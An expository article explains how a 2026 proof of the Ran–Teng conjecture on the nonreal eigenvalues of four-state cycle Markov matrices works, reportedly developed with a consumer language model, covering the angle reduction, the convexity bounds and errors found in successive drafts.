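# The ChatGPT-5.2 proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture: how it works and how it was checked

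## The conjecture: which eigenvalues a four-state cycle can have

The Ran–Teng conjecture concerns Markov chains with four states arranged in a ring, where at each step the chain either stays in its current state or moves to the next one. In 2024, André Ran and Zi En Teng conjectured that all nonreal eigenvalues of such chains lie in a particular region of the complex plane. Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) proved this in 2026 with ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), a language model that OpenAI offers to ordinary subscribers. They also proved that every point of the region is an eigenvalue of such a chain. The process paper, *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues, February 2026), describes how the researchers and the model arrived at the proof. The proof paper, *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Vagenende, Verbeken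 and colleagues, May 2026), contains only the mathematics.

### Markov chains and their eigenvalues

A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probabilities of its next step depend only on its current state. A square table A holds these probabilities, with the chance of stepping from state j to state k in row j and column k. No entry is negative and every row sums to 1, which makes A a row-stochastic matrix. If the row vector p lists the chances of starting in each state, then pA lists the chances of being in each state after one step, and pAᵗ lists them after t steps.

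A number λ is an eigenvalue of A if some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. Every row-stochastic matrix has the eigenvalue 1, with the all-ones vector as v, and no eigenvalue lies outside the unit disc. The other eigenvalues determine whether the effect of the chain's starting state fades, and how fast. *The Karpelevič Region Revisited* (2020) gives this as part of the reason for the large literature on them. Except in degenerate cases, the starting distribution splits into pieces, and each step multiplies each piece by its own eigenvalue.

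For a real eigenvalue such as 0.5, the piece halves at every step. Because the entries of A are real, a nonreal eigenvalue λ = a + ib always comes with its mirror image a − ib, and the two pieces together form a damped oscillation. If λ makes an angle θ with the positive real axis, the oscillation shrinks by a factor of |λ|, the length of λ, at each step and has a period of 360°/θ steps. For example, 0.3 + 0.4i has length 0.5 and angle 53.1°, so its oscillation halves at each step and has a period of about 6.8 steps. Chains on a ring naturally oscillate this way. A chain that starts in state 1 is more likely than average to be back there about one lap later. The effect is a little weaker after another lap because the random waiting times make the chain's position less predictable.

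### Kolmogorov's question and the region K4

In 1937 Andrey Kolmogorov asked which complex numbers can be an eigenvalue of an n×n row-stochastic matrix. Nikolai Dmitriev and Eugene Dynkin answered part of the question in 1946, and Fridrikh Karpelevich settled it in 1951. *A matricial view of the Karpelevič Theorem* (Johnson and Paparella, 2016) recounts this history. For each n, the answer is a region inside the unit disc. It touches the unit circle exactly at the roots of unity of order at most n, and arcs join each of these points to the next.

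Karpelevich's own statement of the arcs is hard to use. Munger, Nickerson and Paparella (2023), in *Demystifying the Karpelevič theorem*, call it "long and complicated" and his methods of proof nebulous. Most people now use a short polynomial form that Hisashi Ito published in 1997, but Ito showed only that his form is equivalent to Karpelevich's. Two of the VUB researchers, Verbeken and Ginis (2026), have since proved the theorem without assuming any part of the original result, in *A proof of the Karpelevič theorem via invariant polygons*.

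The case that matters here is n = 4, and its region is K4. The upper half of its boundary runs through 1, i, the cube root of unity −1/2 + (√3/2)i, and −1. Ito's form gives one equation for each of the three arcs, with a parameter β running between 0 and 1:

- from 1 to i, (λ − β)⁴ = (1 − β)⁴, whose relevant solution is λ = β + (1 − β)i, a straight line;
- from i to the cube root of unity, λ⁴ = βλ + 1 − β;
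- from the cube root of unity to −1, (λ² − β)² = (1 − β)²λ.

K4 consists of the line segments from 0 to these arcs and to their reflections in the real axis. To the right of the imaginary axis, only the straight line and its reflection bound K4, so there K4 is the set of points with a + |b| ≤ 1. This inequality is the case n = 4 of an older and simpler bound, a + |b| tan(π/n) ≤ 1. *The NIEP*, a survey by Johnson, Marijuán and colleagues, credits that bound to Dmitriev and Dynkin and, independently, to Karpelevich.

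Karpelevich's theorem allows all sixteen entries of the matrix to be positive. Forbidding some transitions can shrink the region but not enlarge it, and the theorem doesn't determine by how much. The second arc, for example, can be lost. Johnson and Paparella obtain it from a chain that goes round four states but sometimes jumps from state 4 straight to state 2, which shortens the lap from four steps to three. Their construction doesn't work if that jump is forbidden.

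A second example, closer to the conjecture, is the chain that stays put with probability 0.1625, moves to the next state round the ring with probability 0.6125, and goes to each of the two remaining states with probability 0.1125. It has the eigenvalue 0.05 + 0.5i, so this number belongs to K4. Membership in K4 does not determine whether a chain that moves only along the ring can also have this eigenvalue.

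### What Ran and Teng conjectured

The chains in question have matrices of the form

```
  α₁      1−α₁    0       0
  0       α₂      1−α₂    0
  0       0       α₃      1−α₃
  1−α₄    0       0       α₄
```

A matrix of this kind is called a 4-cycle matrix, and α_k is the waiting probability of state k. At least eight of the matrix's sixteen entries are always zero. The spectral region of a family of matrices is the set of all eigenvalues of the matrices in it, so K4 is the spectral region of the 4×4 row-stochastic matrices. The conjecture concerns the spectral region of the 4-cycle matrices.

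Ran and Teng came to the conjecture from a harder problem, the nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem, which asks which complete lists of n numbers are the eigenvalues of some n×n matrix without negative entries. Johnson, Marijuán and colleagues report that it is solved up to n = 4 and open from n = 5 on. In *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three* (2024), Ran and Teng added the requirement that certain entries be zero, solved the 3×3 case completely, and made some remarks about dimension four. The 3×3 case is easier to handle because one eigenvalue is always 1, so a nonreal eigenvalue and its complex conjugate make up the rest of the list.

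Their result for a ring of three states, which Ran presented in the slides *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in low dimensions*, is a good model for what follows. The nonreal eigenvalues fill a region with two edges. One edge is the line segment from 1 to a nonreal cube root of unity, which also bounds the Karpelevich region for n = 3. The other is part of the circle (a + 1)² + b² = 1, which comes from chains that can stay in place at only one state.

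The circle follows from the eigenvalue equation λ²(λ − α) = 1 − α, where α is the one waiting probability. Dividing out the solution λ = 1 leaves λ² + (1 − α)λ + (1 − α) = 0. The two solutions a ± ib have sum 2a = −(1 − α) and product a² + b² = 1 − α. Hence a² + b² = −2a, which is the equation of the circle.

For four states Ran and Teng proposed a region of the same build: the straight edge of K4 on the right, and on the left a curve from chains with a single waiting state. The place of the circle goes to the zero curve of the polynomial

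G(a,b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b².

Conjecture 20 of their paper is that if all four waiting probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, then every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib of the 4-cycle matrix lies in K4, with a > 0 and G(a,b) > 0.

Ran and Teng had three pieces of support for the conjecture, all in the slides. They computed the eigenvalues of 10,000 random 4-cycle matrices and plotted them against the region. They knew that a one-loop matrix, meaning a 4-cycle matrix in which only one state can wait, has its nonreal eigenvalues on the curve G = 0. And they had noticed that mixing a one-loop matrix with the identity matrix moves its eigenvalues along straight lines towards 1, and that these lines fill the region. This already gave them a way to obtain the points inside the region as eigenvalues, but nobody could rule out the points outside it. Although the random matrices were decent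 evidence, eigenvalues near the edge come from rather special matrices, which random sampling seldom produces. Ran commented in his conclusions that "in dimension four almost everything is still open".

### The shape of the region

The lower half of the picture mirrors the upper half, so from here on b is positive. The right edge of the region is the line a + b = 1 from 1 to i. The left edge is the curve G = 0, which starts at i, bends to the right and returns to the imaginary axis at 0. The region lies between these edges and meets the imaginary axis only at i and at 0, which is one of the real eigenvalues.

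Treating G as a quadratic in b² shows how far right the left curve bends. For a fixed a, the equation G = 0 has real solutions for b² only if (1 + 2a)(1 − 6a) is not negative, which for positive a means a ≤ 1/6. At a = 1/6 the two solutions merge into b² = 11/36, so the curve reaches furthest right at a = 1/6 and b = √11/6 ≈ 0.553. Every smaller positive a gives two values of b, and every b strictly between them is forbidden. At a = 0.05, the forbidden values run from about 0.094 to 0.941, which leaves a narrow permitted range above them, up to the right edge at b = 0.95.

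Two test points will serve throughout. Both satisfy a + b < 1, and both stand for oscillations that roughly halve at each step.

| λ | a + b | G(a,b) | Shrinks per step by the factor | Steps per turn | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4i | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 6.8 | yes |
| 0.05 + 0.5i | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 4.3 | no |

The second point is the eigenvalue of the unrestricted chain described earlier. Its damping is nearly the same as that of the first, so its trouble must lie in the period. Fix a direction by setting b = ca, with c the slope. Then

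G = a² [ ((1 + c²)a + 1)² + 2 − c² ].

When c is at most √3, the bracket is positive for every positive a, so the condition on G excludes nothing. A slope of √3 corresponds to an angle of 60°, or a period of six steps. A 4-cycle can therefore produce oscillations that decay arbitrarily fast if their period is six steps or longer, but for periods between four and six steps the decay rate is limited.

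For 0.05 + 0.5i the slope is 10, and the bracket is nonnegative only when a is at least about 0.0881. The right edge meets the same ray at a = 1/11 ≈ 0.0909. Between these two values |λ| goes from 0.886 to 0.914, so an oscillation of this period must lose between 8.6 and 11.4 per cent of its size at each step. At 0.05 + 0.5i it would lose about half, so that point is excluded. Roughly speaking, a chain that goes round four states in little more than four steps can spend very little time waiting, and only random waiting could blur its position.

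### The theorem

Vagenende and colleagues proved more than Conjecture 20. Their theorem also allows waiting probabilities of 0, though still not of 1. If a + ib is a nonreal eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix, then 0 ≤ a < 1, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≥ 0. Conjecture 20 covers only this direction. The theorem also includes the converse, that every nonreal number meeting these three conditions is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix.

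The conjecture's strict inequalities have become weak ones because waiting probabilities can now be 0. The points with G = 0 come from one-loop matrices, in which three of the waiting probabilities are 0. Ran and Teng's wording excluded those matrices.

The real eigenvalues fill the whole interval from −1 to 1. If all four states move on with the same probability x, the matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − 2x, which falls from 1 to −1 as x rises from 0 to 1. The definition excludes x = 0, where the chain never moves, but 1 is an eigenvalue of every row-stochastic matrix. The full spectral region is therefore this interval together with the nonreal region and its mirror image.

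The proof of the first direction turns the eigenvalue equation into a question about four angles, a method that goes back to Dmitriev and Dynkin's 1946 work. Like Kolmogorov's question, the theorem is about individual eigenvalues. A 4-cycle matrix with a nonreal pair of eigenvalues also has the eigenvalue 1 and a fourth eigenvalue. Which values the fourth can take for a given pair is a separate problem, closer to the one Ran and Teng started from.

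The papers appeared in this order:

- 2024: Ran and Teng, with Conjecture 20, in the *Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra*, volume 40, pages 506–537.
- 21 February 2026: the process paper by Verbeken and colleagues, 41 pages, with successive versions of the proof in an appendix.
- 16 March 2026: the university's press statement, VUB's *Chatgpt can autonomously provide mathematical proofs* (2026).
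- 7 May 2026: the proof paper by Vagenende and colleagues.
- September 2026: the new proof of Karpelevich's theorem by Verbeken and Ginis, who also cite an extension of the four-state result to cycles of every length.

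## Turning the eigenvalue equation into a condition on four angles

The theorem concerns whether a given nonreal number λ = a + ib is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix for some choice of the four waiting probabilities. The proof replaces the four probabilities with four angles. For λ to be an eigenvalue, the angles must add up to a full turn, and a second sum computed from them must be zero.

### The product equation

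Suppose that λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix with waiting probabilities α₁, …, α₄, and let v be an eigenvector with entries v₁, …, v₄. Row k of the matrix involves only state k and the next state, so row k of Av = λv is α_k v_k + (1 − α_k)v_{k+1} = λv_k, where v₅ means v₁. Rearranged, this is

(λ − α_k) v_k = (1 − α_k) v_{k+1}.

None of the four entries of v can be 0. If v_k were 0, the left side would be 0, and because 1 − α_k is positive, v_{k+1} would have to be 0 too. Repeating this around the cycle would make every entry 0, but an eigenvector is nonzero. The argument needs every waiting probability to be below 1, since a row with α_k = 1 does not constrain v_{k+1}.

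Multiplying the four rows together puts v₁v₂v₃v₄ on both sides. It is not 0, so it cancels, and what remains is the product equation:

(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)(1 − α₄).

For example, if all four states have waiting probability 0.5, then λ = 0.5 + 0.5i solves the eigenvalue equation, because each factor on the left is 0.5i and (0.5i)⁴ = 0.0625 = 0.5⁴.

This shows that every eigenvalue satisfies the product equation. The proof also needs the converse, because it later constructs matrices by solving the equation. All four drafts that Verbeken and colleagues print derive the equation from the rows, but Versions A and B omit the converse, even though their last step uses it. Versions C and D include it. If we set v₁ = 1 and compute v₂, v₃ and v₄ from the first three rows, the fourth row holds exactly when the product equation does.

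Vagenende and colleagues state, without deriving it, that the product equation is the characteristic equation of the matrix. Verbeken and Ginis (2026), in *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, give a short derivation that works for a cycle of any length. Each term of the determinant of λI − A takes one entry from every row and every column. A term that takes the off-diagonal entry in one row must also take it in the next, and so on round the cycle. Only two terms can therefore be nonzero, the product of the diagonal entries and the product round the cycle, and the determinant equals the left side of the product equation minus the right side. So λ is an eigenvalue if and only if it satisfies the product equation.

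### From waiting probabilities to angles

The product equation is one complex equation, so it imposes two real conditions on four unknowns. Usually many real quadruples α₁, …, α₄ satisfy it. The hard part is deciding whether any of them has all four numbers in [0, 1).

Two substitutions tidy it up. Let t_k = 1 − α_k, the probability that state k passes the chain on, and let z = λ − 1. Then λ − α_k = z + t_k, and the equation becomes

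(z + t₁)(z + t₂)(z + t₃)(z + t₄) = t₁t₂t₃t₄,

with every t_k in (0, 1]. Write z = x + iy, so that x = a − 1 and y = b.

For a complex number w, Arg w is the angle that the arrow from 0 to w makes with the positive real axis. The proof replaces each t by the angle u = Arg(z + t). The point z + t always has height b > 0, so u lies strictly between 0 and π. As t increases from 0 to 1, the point moves right from λ − 1 to λ, and u decreases from M = Arg(λ − 1) to m = Arg λ. Since t = 1 is allowed but t = 0 is not, t in (0, 1] corresponds exactly to u in [m, M).

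We can also picture this with λ fixed. Because z + t = λ − α, the angle u is the direction from the point α on the real axis to λ. This direction is m when α = 0 and turns towards M as α increases towards 1. So a state that never waits has the angle m, and one that almost always waits has an angle close to M.

To get back from the angle to the probability, note that cot u = (x + t)/y, which gives

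t = y cot u − x.

As u increases from 0 to π, cot u falls continuously from +∞ to −∞, so each t corresponds to exactly one u. In terms of this angle, |z + t| = y/sin u.

This change of variable comes from Dmitriev and Dynkin's *On characteristic roots of stochastic matrices* (1946). Verbeken and colleagues summarise the "trigonometric method" in three steps: derive a multiplicative constraint from the eigenvector equations, rewrite it in terms of arguments, and find the boundary of the region using convexity and majorization. Majorization compares how unevenly two lists with the same sum are spread. Dmitriev and Dynkin used this method to find the eigenvalue regions of all n×n row-stochastic matrices for n = 2 to 5.

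In a 4-cycle matrix, each row links only two neighbouring entries of the eigenvector, so the four row equations can be multiplied into one without losing any information about λ. This doesn't work for an unrestricted 4×4 matrix, where a row can mix all four entries. The 4-cycle structure also sets the limits on the angles, with m coming from the requirement α ≥ 0 and M from α < 1. Dmitriev and Dynkin used angles to find a boundary, but for 4-cycles the angles also give an exact test of whether a nonreal number is an eigenvalue of such a matrix.

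### One condition on directions, one on lengths

Each factor on the left of the equation has a length and a direction: z + t_k = |z + t_k|e^{iu_k}. Multiplying complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. The product t₁t₂t₃t₄ on the right is a positive number and points in the direction 0, so the four angles must add up to a whole number of full turns. Each angle lies strictly between 0 and π, which puts their sum strictly between 0 and 4π. The only multiple of 2π in that range is 2π itself, and so

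u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 2π.

With five or more states, other multiples would also fit.

The lengths must agree as well, so |z + t₁||z + t₂||z + t₃||z + t₄| = t₁t₂t₃t₄. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. Define

F(u) = log|z + t| − log t = log( |λ − α| / (1 − α) ),

where t and α are the values that belong to the angle u. Then the condition is

F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄) = 0.

F compares the distance from α to λ with the distance from α to 1. It is negative if α is closer to λ and positive if α is closer to 1. As α approaches 1, F grows without bound.

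In the drafts and the proof paper, F appears as log(y/sin u) − log(y cot u − x). Verbeken and Ginis found a simpler form, F(u) = log(sin M / sin(M − u)). It comes from the law of sines in the triangle with corners α, 1 and λ, where the angle at 1 is π − M and the angle at λ is M − u. In this form, F depends on λ only through M. The other angle, m, only sets the lower limit for u.

Both conditions describe how the eigenvector's entries change around the cycle. By the row equations, v_{k+1}/v_k = (λ − α_k)/(1 − α_k), a number with angle u_k and length e^{F(u_k)}. So from state k to the next, the entry turns through the angle u_k and its size changes by the factor e^{F(u_k)}. After one lap, it must return to v₁. The first condition means that it has made exactly one full turn, and the second that its changes in size have cancelled.

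### The exact criterion

Let P be the set of all choices of four angles in [m, M) that add up to 2π, and let Ψ(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) be the sum of the four values of F. The derivation so far shows that every nonreal eigenvalue gives a point of P where Ψ = 0.

Conversely, given such a point, the formula t = y cot u − x produces four numbers t_k in (0, 1]. The product of the z + t_k has total angle 2π, so it is a positive number, and its size is t₁t₂t₃t₄ because Ψ = 0. So the product equation holds, and the matrix with waiting probabilities 1 − t_k has the eigenvalue λ. Vagenende and colleagues therefore conclude that a nonreal λ is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when Ψ is 0 somewhere on P.

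P is the part of a four-dimensional box where the coordinates have a fixed sum. Since P contains the line segment between any two of its points and Ψ is continuous, the values of Ψ on P form an interval. To find out whether 0 is one of them, it's enough to know how low and how high Ψ can go on P. Both limits can be computed because F is convex.

The requirement that P be nonempty already gives the first part of the theorem. Four angles that add up to 2π have the average π/2. All of them are at least m and less than M, so

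m ≤ π/2 < M.

Because m is the direction of λ from 0, the first inequality means that λ lies on or to the right of the imaginary axis, so a ≥ 0. Because M is the direction of λ from 1, the second inequality means that λ lies to the left of the vertical line through 1, so a < 1. Conversely, if 0 ≤ a < 1, then four right angles form a point of P.

Only a ≥ 0 adds a restriction, since every nonreal number in the unit disc has a < 1. It excludes all of K4 to the left of the imaginary axis. For example, the cube root of unity −1/2 + (√3/2)i is a corner of K4 and has m = 120°. Four angles of at least 120° add up to at least 480°, so no 4-cycle matrix has this eigenvalue.

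### The arctan formula

The whole reduction depends on the exact correspondence between t and u. Version 1 of the proof paper justifies that correspondence with a formula that is wrong for part of the range:

u = arctan( y/(x + t) ).

The arctangent only returns angles between −90° and 90°, so the formula is correct only when x + t is positive. When t is less than 1 − a, or equivalently when the state's waiting probability exceeds a, x + t is negative. The true angle is then obtuse, and the formula gives a value 180° too small. For example, if λ = 0.3 + 0.4i and a state waits with probability 0.7, then z + t = −0.4 + 0.4i, which points in the direction 135°, but the formula gives arctan(−1) = −45°. At t = 1 − a the formula divides by zero.

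The four angles add up to 360°, so unless all of them are right angles, at least one is obtuse. Taken literally, the formula gives only angles below 90°. Four such angles cannot add up to 360°, so the theorem would apply to no cases.

Vagenende and colleagues use the formula to argue that u is continuous and strictly decreasing in t, but the function they wrote down is neither. For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, its value starts near −29.7°, falls towards −90°, jumps to 90° at t = 0.7 and then falls to 53.1°. The true angle starts near 150.3° and falls to 53.1° without a jump.

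The conclusion still holds because it follows directly from the cotangent formula in the same paper, t = y cot u − x. The derivative of t with respect to u is −y/sin²u, which is negative between 0 and π. At u = m the formula gives t = 1, and as u approaches M, t approaches 0. So t falls continuously and strictly from 1 towards 0 as u rises from m towards M, and the reverse map is also continuous and strictly decreasing. The later steps of the proof rely on the cotangent formula and the definition of u as an argument, not on the faulty expression. Adding 180° to the arctangent when x + t is negative, and setting u = 90° when x + t is zero, would repair the faulty expression. In their paper on longer cycles, Verbeken and Ginis prove the correspondence from the cotangent alone.

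The faulty arctangent formula seems to have passed into the proof paper from Version D. It first appears in Version C, which Verbeken and colleagues describe as the first draft to deal with all the correctness-critical steps. They list incorrect quadrant handling for the arctangent among the faults of Version A, but as printed, Versions A and B use only the cotangent formula to relate t and u.

### The two test points

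For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, the direction from 0 is m = 53.1° and the direction from 1 is M = 150.3°. For λ = 0.05 + 0.5i, they are m = 84.3° and M = 152.2°. Both points satisfy m ≤ 90° < M, so P is nonempty for both. The angle and the value of F for a state depend on its waiting probability as follows:

| Waiting probability α | u for 0.3 + 0.4i | F(u) | u for 0.05 + 0.5i | F(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.1° | −0.69 | 84.3° | −0.69 |
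| 0.3 | 90.0° | −0.56 | 116.6° | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 116.6° | −0.11 | 132.0° | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 135.0° | 0.63 | 142.4° | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 146.3° | 1.98 | 149.5° | 2.29 |
| approaching 1 | 150.3° | unbounded | 152.2° | unbounded |

The second point, 0.05 + 0.5i, fails. Each of its angles is at least 84.3°, so any three add up to at least 252.9°. Since all four must total 360°, the fourth can be at most 107.1°. By the cotangent formula, that angle corresponds to a waiting probability of about 0.204, so no state in a 4-cycle with this eigenvalue could wait more than about a fifth of the time.

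But for this λ, F is negative when the waiting probability is below about 0.393. All four values of F would be negative, so their sum could not be 0. Therefore 0.05 + 0.5i is not an eigenvalue of any 4-cycle matrix.

The angles can vary much more for the first point. Even if one angle is close to its limit of 150.3°, the other three only have to average about 69.9°, well above their minimum of 53.1°. One state can therefore have any waiting probability below 1, including those for which F is large and positive. Four right angles, which correspond to four states that each wait with probability 0.3, give Ψ = 4 × (−0.56) ≈ −2.24, so 0.3 + 0.4i is not an eigenvalue of that matrix. Showing that it is an eigenvalue of another one requires finding how far Ψ can rise when the angles are unequal.

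## The smallest and largest values of the sum, and the two inequalities behind them

Whether λ is an eigenvalue now depends only on the smallest and largest values of Ψ on P. Both values follow from the upward curve of F's graph. If four inputs of such a function have a fixed total, the sum of its values is smallest when the inputs are equal, by Jensen's inequality, and largest when they are as unequal as the constraints allow, by Karamata's inequality.

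### Convexity and Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. It is strictly convex if the line runs above the graph everywhere between the two points. For example, f(x) = x² is strictly convex. At x = 3, the line from (1, 1) to (5, 25) has height 13, while the graph has height 9. A function with a positive second derivative is strictly convex because its slope keeps increasing.

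Jensen's inequality is the fact that, for a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. For example, the numbers 6, 3, 2 and 1 average 3, and their squares average 50/4 = 12.5, which is more than 3² = 9.

For four numbers, two rounds of averaging in pairs prove the inequality. For example, the numbers 6, 3, 2 and 1 add up to 12, and their squares add up to 50. The first round replaces 6 and 3 with two copies of their midpoint, 4.5, and replaces 2 and 1 with two copies of 1.5. The total is still 12, but the sum of the squares falls to 45. The second round pairs each 4.5 with a 1.5 and replaces both with 3, so the sum of the squares falls to 36, which is four times 3². For any convex function, these replacements cannot raise the sum of the function's values, because the graph at the midpoint of two numbers lies on or below the line joining their points on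 the graph. If the function is strictly convex, the sum stays the same through both rounds only if all four numbers were already equal.

### Why F is strictly convex

The first derivative of the drafts' formula, F(u) = log(y/sin u) − log(y cot u − x) with x = a − 1 and y = b, is

F′(u) = −cot u + y / (sin²u · (y cot u − x)).

Differentiating again and putting everything over a common denominator makes every term with a cotangent in the numerator cancel. What remains is

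F″(u) = (x² + y²) / ((y cot u − x)² sin²u).

This is positive because y is positive. Verbeken and colleagues print four drafts, and only Version C includes the full calculation. Version D, the last draft, instead refers to a direct computation "as in the user's draft", a remark left over from the chat with the model.

The shorter form that Verbeken and Ginis found, F(u) = log(sin M / sin(M − u)), makes the calculation almost immediate:

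F′(u) = cot(M − u), and F″(u) = 1/sin²(M − u).

The two second derivatives are equal because x² + y² = y²/sin²M and y cot u − x = y sin(M − u)/(sin u sin M). The shorter form shows that the second derivative of F is at least 1 and grows without bound as u approaches M.

F is defined only for u below M, because its second logarithm requires y cot u − x, the probability t of moving on, to be positive. All four drafts and the proof paper incorrectly state that F is strictly convex for every u between 0 and π. Vagenende and colleagues never use F outside its valid range, because every angle in P is below M, so the error does not affect the proof.

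### The smallest value and the inequality a + b ≤ 1

Any four angles in P have the average π/2, so by Jensen's inequality

Ψ(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) ≥ 4F(π/2).

The angle π/2 belongs to the waiting probability α = a, the point on the real axis directly below λ. Its distance from λ is b and its distance from 1 is 1 − a, so F(π/2) = log(b/(1 − a)) and

Ψ ≥ 4 log(b/(1 − a)).

This is the true minimum and not just a lower bound, because four right angles belong to P whenever P is nonempty.

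If λ is an eigenvalue, Ψ is 0 somewhere on P, and so its minimum cannot be positive. Then b/(1 − a) is at most 1, which means that

a + b ≤ 1.

The number 0.4 + 0.7i violates this inequality, although it lies well inside the unit disc. For this number, the minimum of the sum is 4 log(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.62, so the left side of the product equation is at least 1.85 times the right side in absolute value for any choice of angles, and the two cannot be equal. The two test points satisfy the inequality, with minimums of about −2.24 for 0.3 + 0.4i and −2.57 for 0.05 + 0.5i.

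On the line a + b = 1, the minimum is 0. Because F is strictly convex, the sum equals 0 only when all four angles are right angles, and the matrix is then uniform, meaning that its four waiting probabilities are equal, here to a. Each nonreal point of this edge is therefore an eigenvalue of only one 4-cycle matrix.

The inequality was already known, since it also bounds K4 to the right of the imaginary axis. Verbeken and colleagues relied on Karpelevich's theorem for this edge when they wrote the statement they asked the model to prove. The finished proof uses Jensen's inequality instead of that theorem.

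### Majorization and Karamata's inequality

Finding the largest value requires a definition of when one list of numbers is more unequal than another. Suppose two lists have the same length and total, and each is written in decreasing order. One list majorizes the other if its largest number is at least as large as the other's, the sum of its two largest numbers is at least as large as the other's, and so on down the list.

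For example, (9, 1, 1, 1) majorizes (6, 3, 2, 1), because both add up to 12 and the running totals 9, 10, 11 are at least as large as 6, 9, 11. For some pairs of lists, neither majorizes the other. For instance, (6, 2, 2, 2) has a larger first number than (5, 5, 1, 1), but its first two numbers add up to 8, while those of (5, 5, 1, 1) add up to 10.

According to Karamata's inequality, if one list majorizes another, then the sum of a convex function over it is at least as large as the sum over the other. In the example, the squares add up to 84 for (9, 1, 1, 1) and to 50 for (6, 3, 2, 1). If the function is strictly convex, the sums are equal only if the lists contain the same numbers.

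This is because the slope of a convex function is at least as great at larger inputs. If we move some amount from a smaller number to a larger one, the function's value at the larger number rises by at least as much as its value at the smaller one falls. From (6, 3, 2, 1), moving 1 from the third number to the first gives (7, 3, 1, 1), whose squares add up to 60. Moving 2 from the second number to the first then gives (9, 1, 1, 1), whose squares add up to 84. If no number may be smaller than 1, nothing more can be moved, so 84 is the largest possible sum of squares.

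### The largest value in the tight regime

The four angles have the same kind of lower limit. Each must be at least m and their total is 2π. Moving everything above m into one angle gives the list (U, m, m, m), where

U = 2π − 3m.

But each angle must also be below M, so the list (U, m, m, m) belongs to P only if U < M, or equivalently 3m + M > 2π. The tight regime is the case where this inequality holds. U is never below m, because m ≤ π/2 makes U at least π/2.

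To see that (U, m, m, m) majorizes every other choice, take any four angles in P and write them in decreasing order as v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄. The angles left out of each running total are all at least m, so

- v₁ = 2π − (v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ≤ 2π − 3m = U,
- v₁ + v₂ = 2π − (v₃ + v₄) ≤ 2π − 2m = U + m,
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 2π − v₄ ≤ 2π − m = U + 2m.

The right sides are the running totals of (U, m, m, m). By Karamata's inequality, the maximum of Ψ on P is

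3F(m) + F(U),

and only (U, m, m, m) and its rearrangements reach it. The angle m belongs to the waiting probability 0, so at the maximum at most one state can wait. The matrix with these waiting probabilities is a one-loop matrix, and writing the maximum in terms of a and b leads to the polynomial G.

Verbeken and Ginis prove the same maximum without mentioning majorization. In the tight regime, if U is greater than m, P is a tetrahedron whose corners are the four rearrangements of (U, m, m, m). Every point of P is a weighted average of these corners. Since Ψ is convex, its value at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners. Those four values are equal, so their common value is the maximum.

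If λ lies on the imaginary axis, then m = U = π/2 and the tetrahedron shrinks to a single point. All four angles must then be right angles, so Ψ = 4 log b. This is 0 only if b = 1, so i is the only eigenvalue a 4-cycle matrix can have on the positive imaginary axis.

For the test point 0.05 + 0.5i, 3m + M is about 7.07 radians. This exceeds 2π ≈ 6.28, so the point is in the tight regime. Here U ≈ 107.1°, and the maximum is

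3 × (−0.688) + (−0.419) ≈ −2.48.

The minimum was −2.57, so Ψ can vary only slightly. In the product equation, the left side is always between 7.7 and 8.3 per cent as long as the right side. The exact maximum is enough to settle every case in the tight regime, whereas the earlier argument from the sign of F works only for some points.

### A gap in the early majorization step

The model's first outline of the proof already included Jensen's and Karamata's inequalities. Verbeken and colleagues then asked for a "hypercritical review", which found what they call a "fatal gap" in the constrained Karamata step. Their paper does not describe the gap but cites a chat transcript (Transcript 2) for it.

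The word "constrained" suggests that the difficulty lay in the upper limit M. The list (U, m, m, m) has the largest running totals whether or not U is below M. But if U is M or more, the list doesn't belong to P and F(U) doesn't exist, so Karamata's inequality gives no maximum. An argument that finds the most unequal list and evaluates Ψ there, without checking that U is below M, would fail for points such as 0.3 + 0.4i.

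All four printed drafts avoid this by treating the tight regime separately from the case 3m + M ≤ 2π. Versions A, B and C check only one part of the majorization, that v₁ is at most U, and assert the rest. Version D checks all three running totals, and Vagenende and colleagues kept those checks. The checks missing from A, B and C were easy to supply because each follows from the lower limit m in the same way.

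### When the sum has no upper limit

If 3m + M ≤ 2π, one angle can approach M while the other three stay within their limits. Choose u₄ just below M and divide the remainder equally:

u₁ = u₂ = u₃ = (2π − u₄)/3.

These three angles must also lie between m and M. They are greater than (2π − M)/3 because u₄ is less than M, and (2π − M)/3 is at least m because 3m + M ≤ 2π, so the lower limit holds. As u₄ approaches M, the three angles approach (2π − M)/3, which is less than M because M is greater than π/2. So the upper limit also holds once u₄ is close enough to M.

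As u₄ approaches M, the waiting probability of state 4 approaches 1 and F(u₄) grows without bound. The other three values of F stay bounded, so Ψ has no upper limit.

The test point 0.3 + 0.4i belongs to this case, since 3m + M is about 5.40 radians. The following values come from the construction above:

| Waiting probability of state 4 | u₄ | Each of the other angles | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90.0° | 90.0° | −2.24 |
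| 0.90 | 146.3° | 71.2° | −0.07 |
| 0.95 | 148.4° | 70.5° | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 149.9° | 70.0° | 2.32 |

Ψ passes through 0 between the second and third rows, so 0.3 + 0.4i is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix. In that matrix, the probability of staying in place for a step is a little over 0.9 at state 4 and about 1/6 at each of the other states.

If P is nonempty, the values of Ψ on P therefore fill one of two intervals:

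- from 4F(π/2) to 3F(m) + F(U), both included, if 3m + M > 2π;
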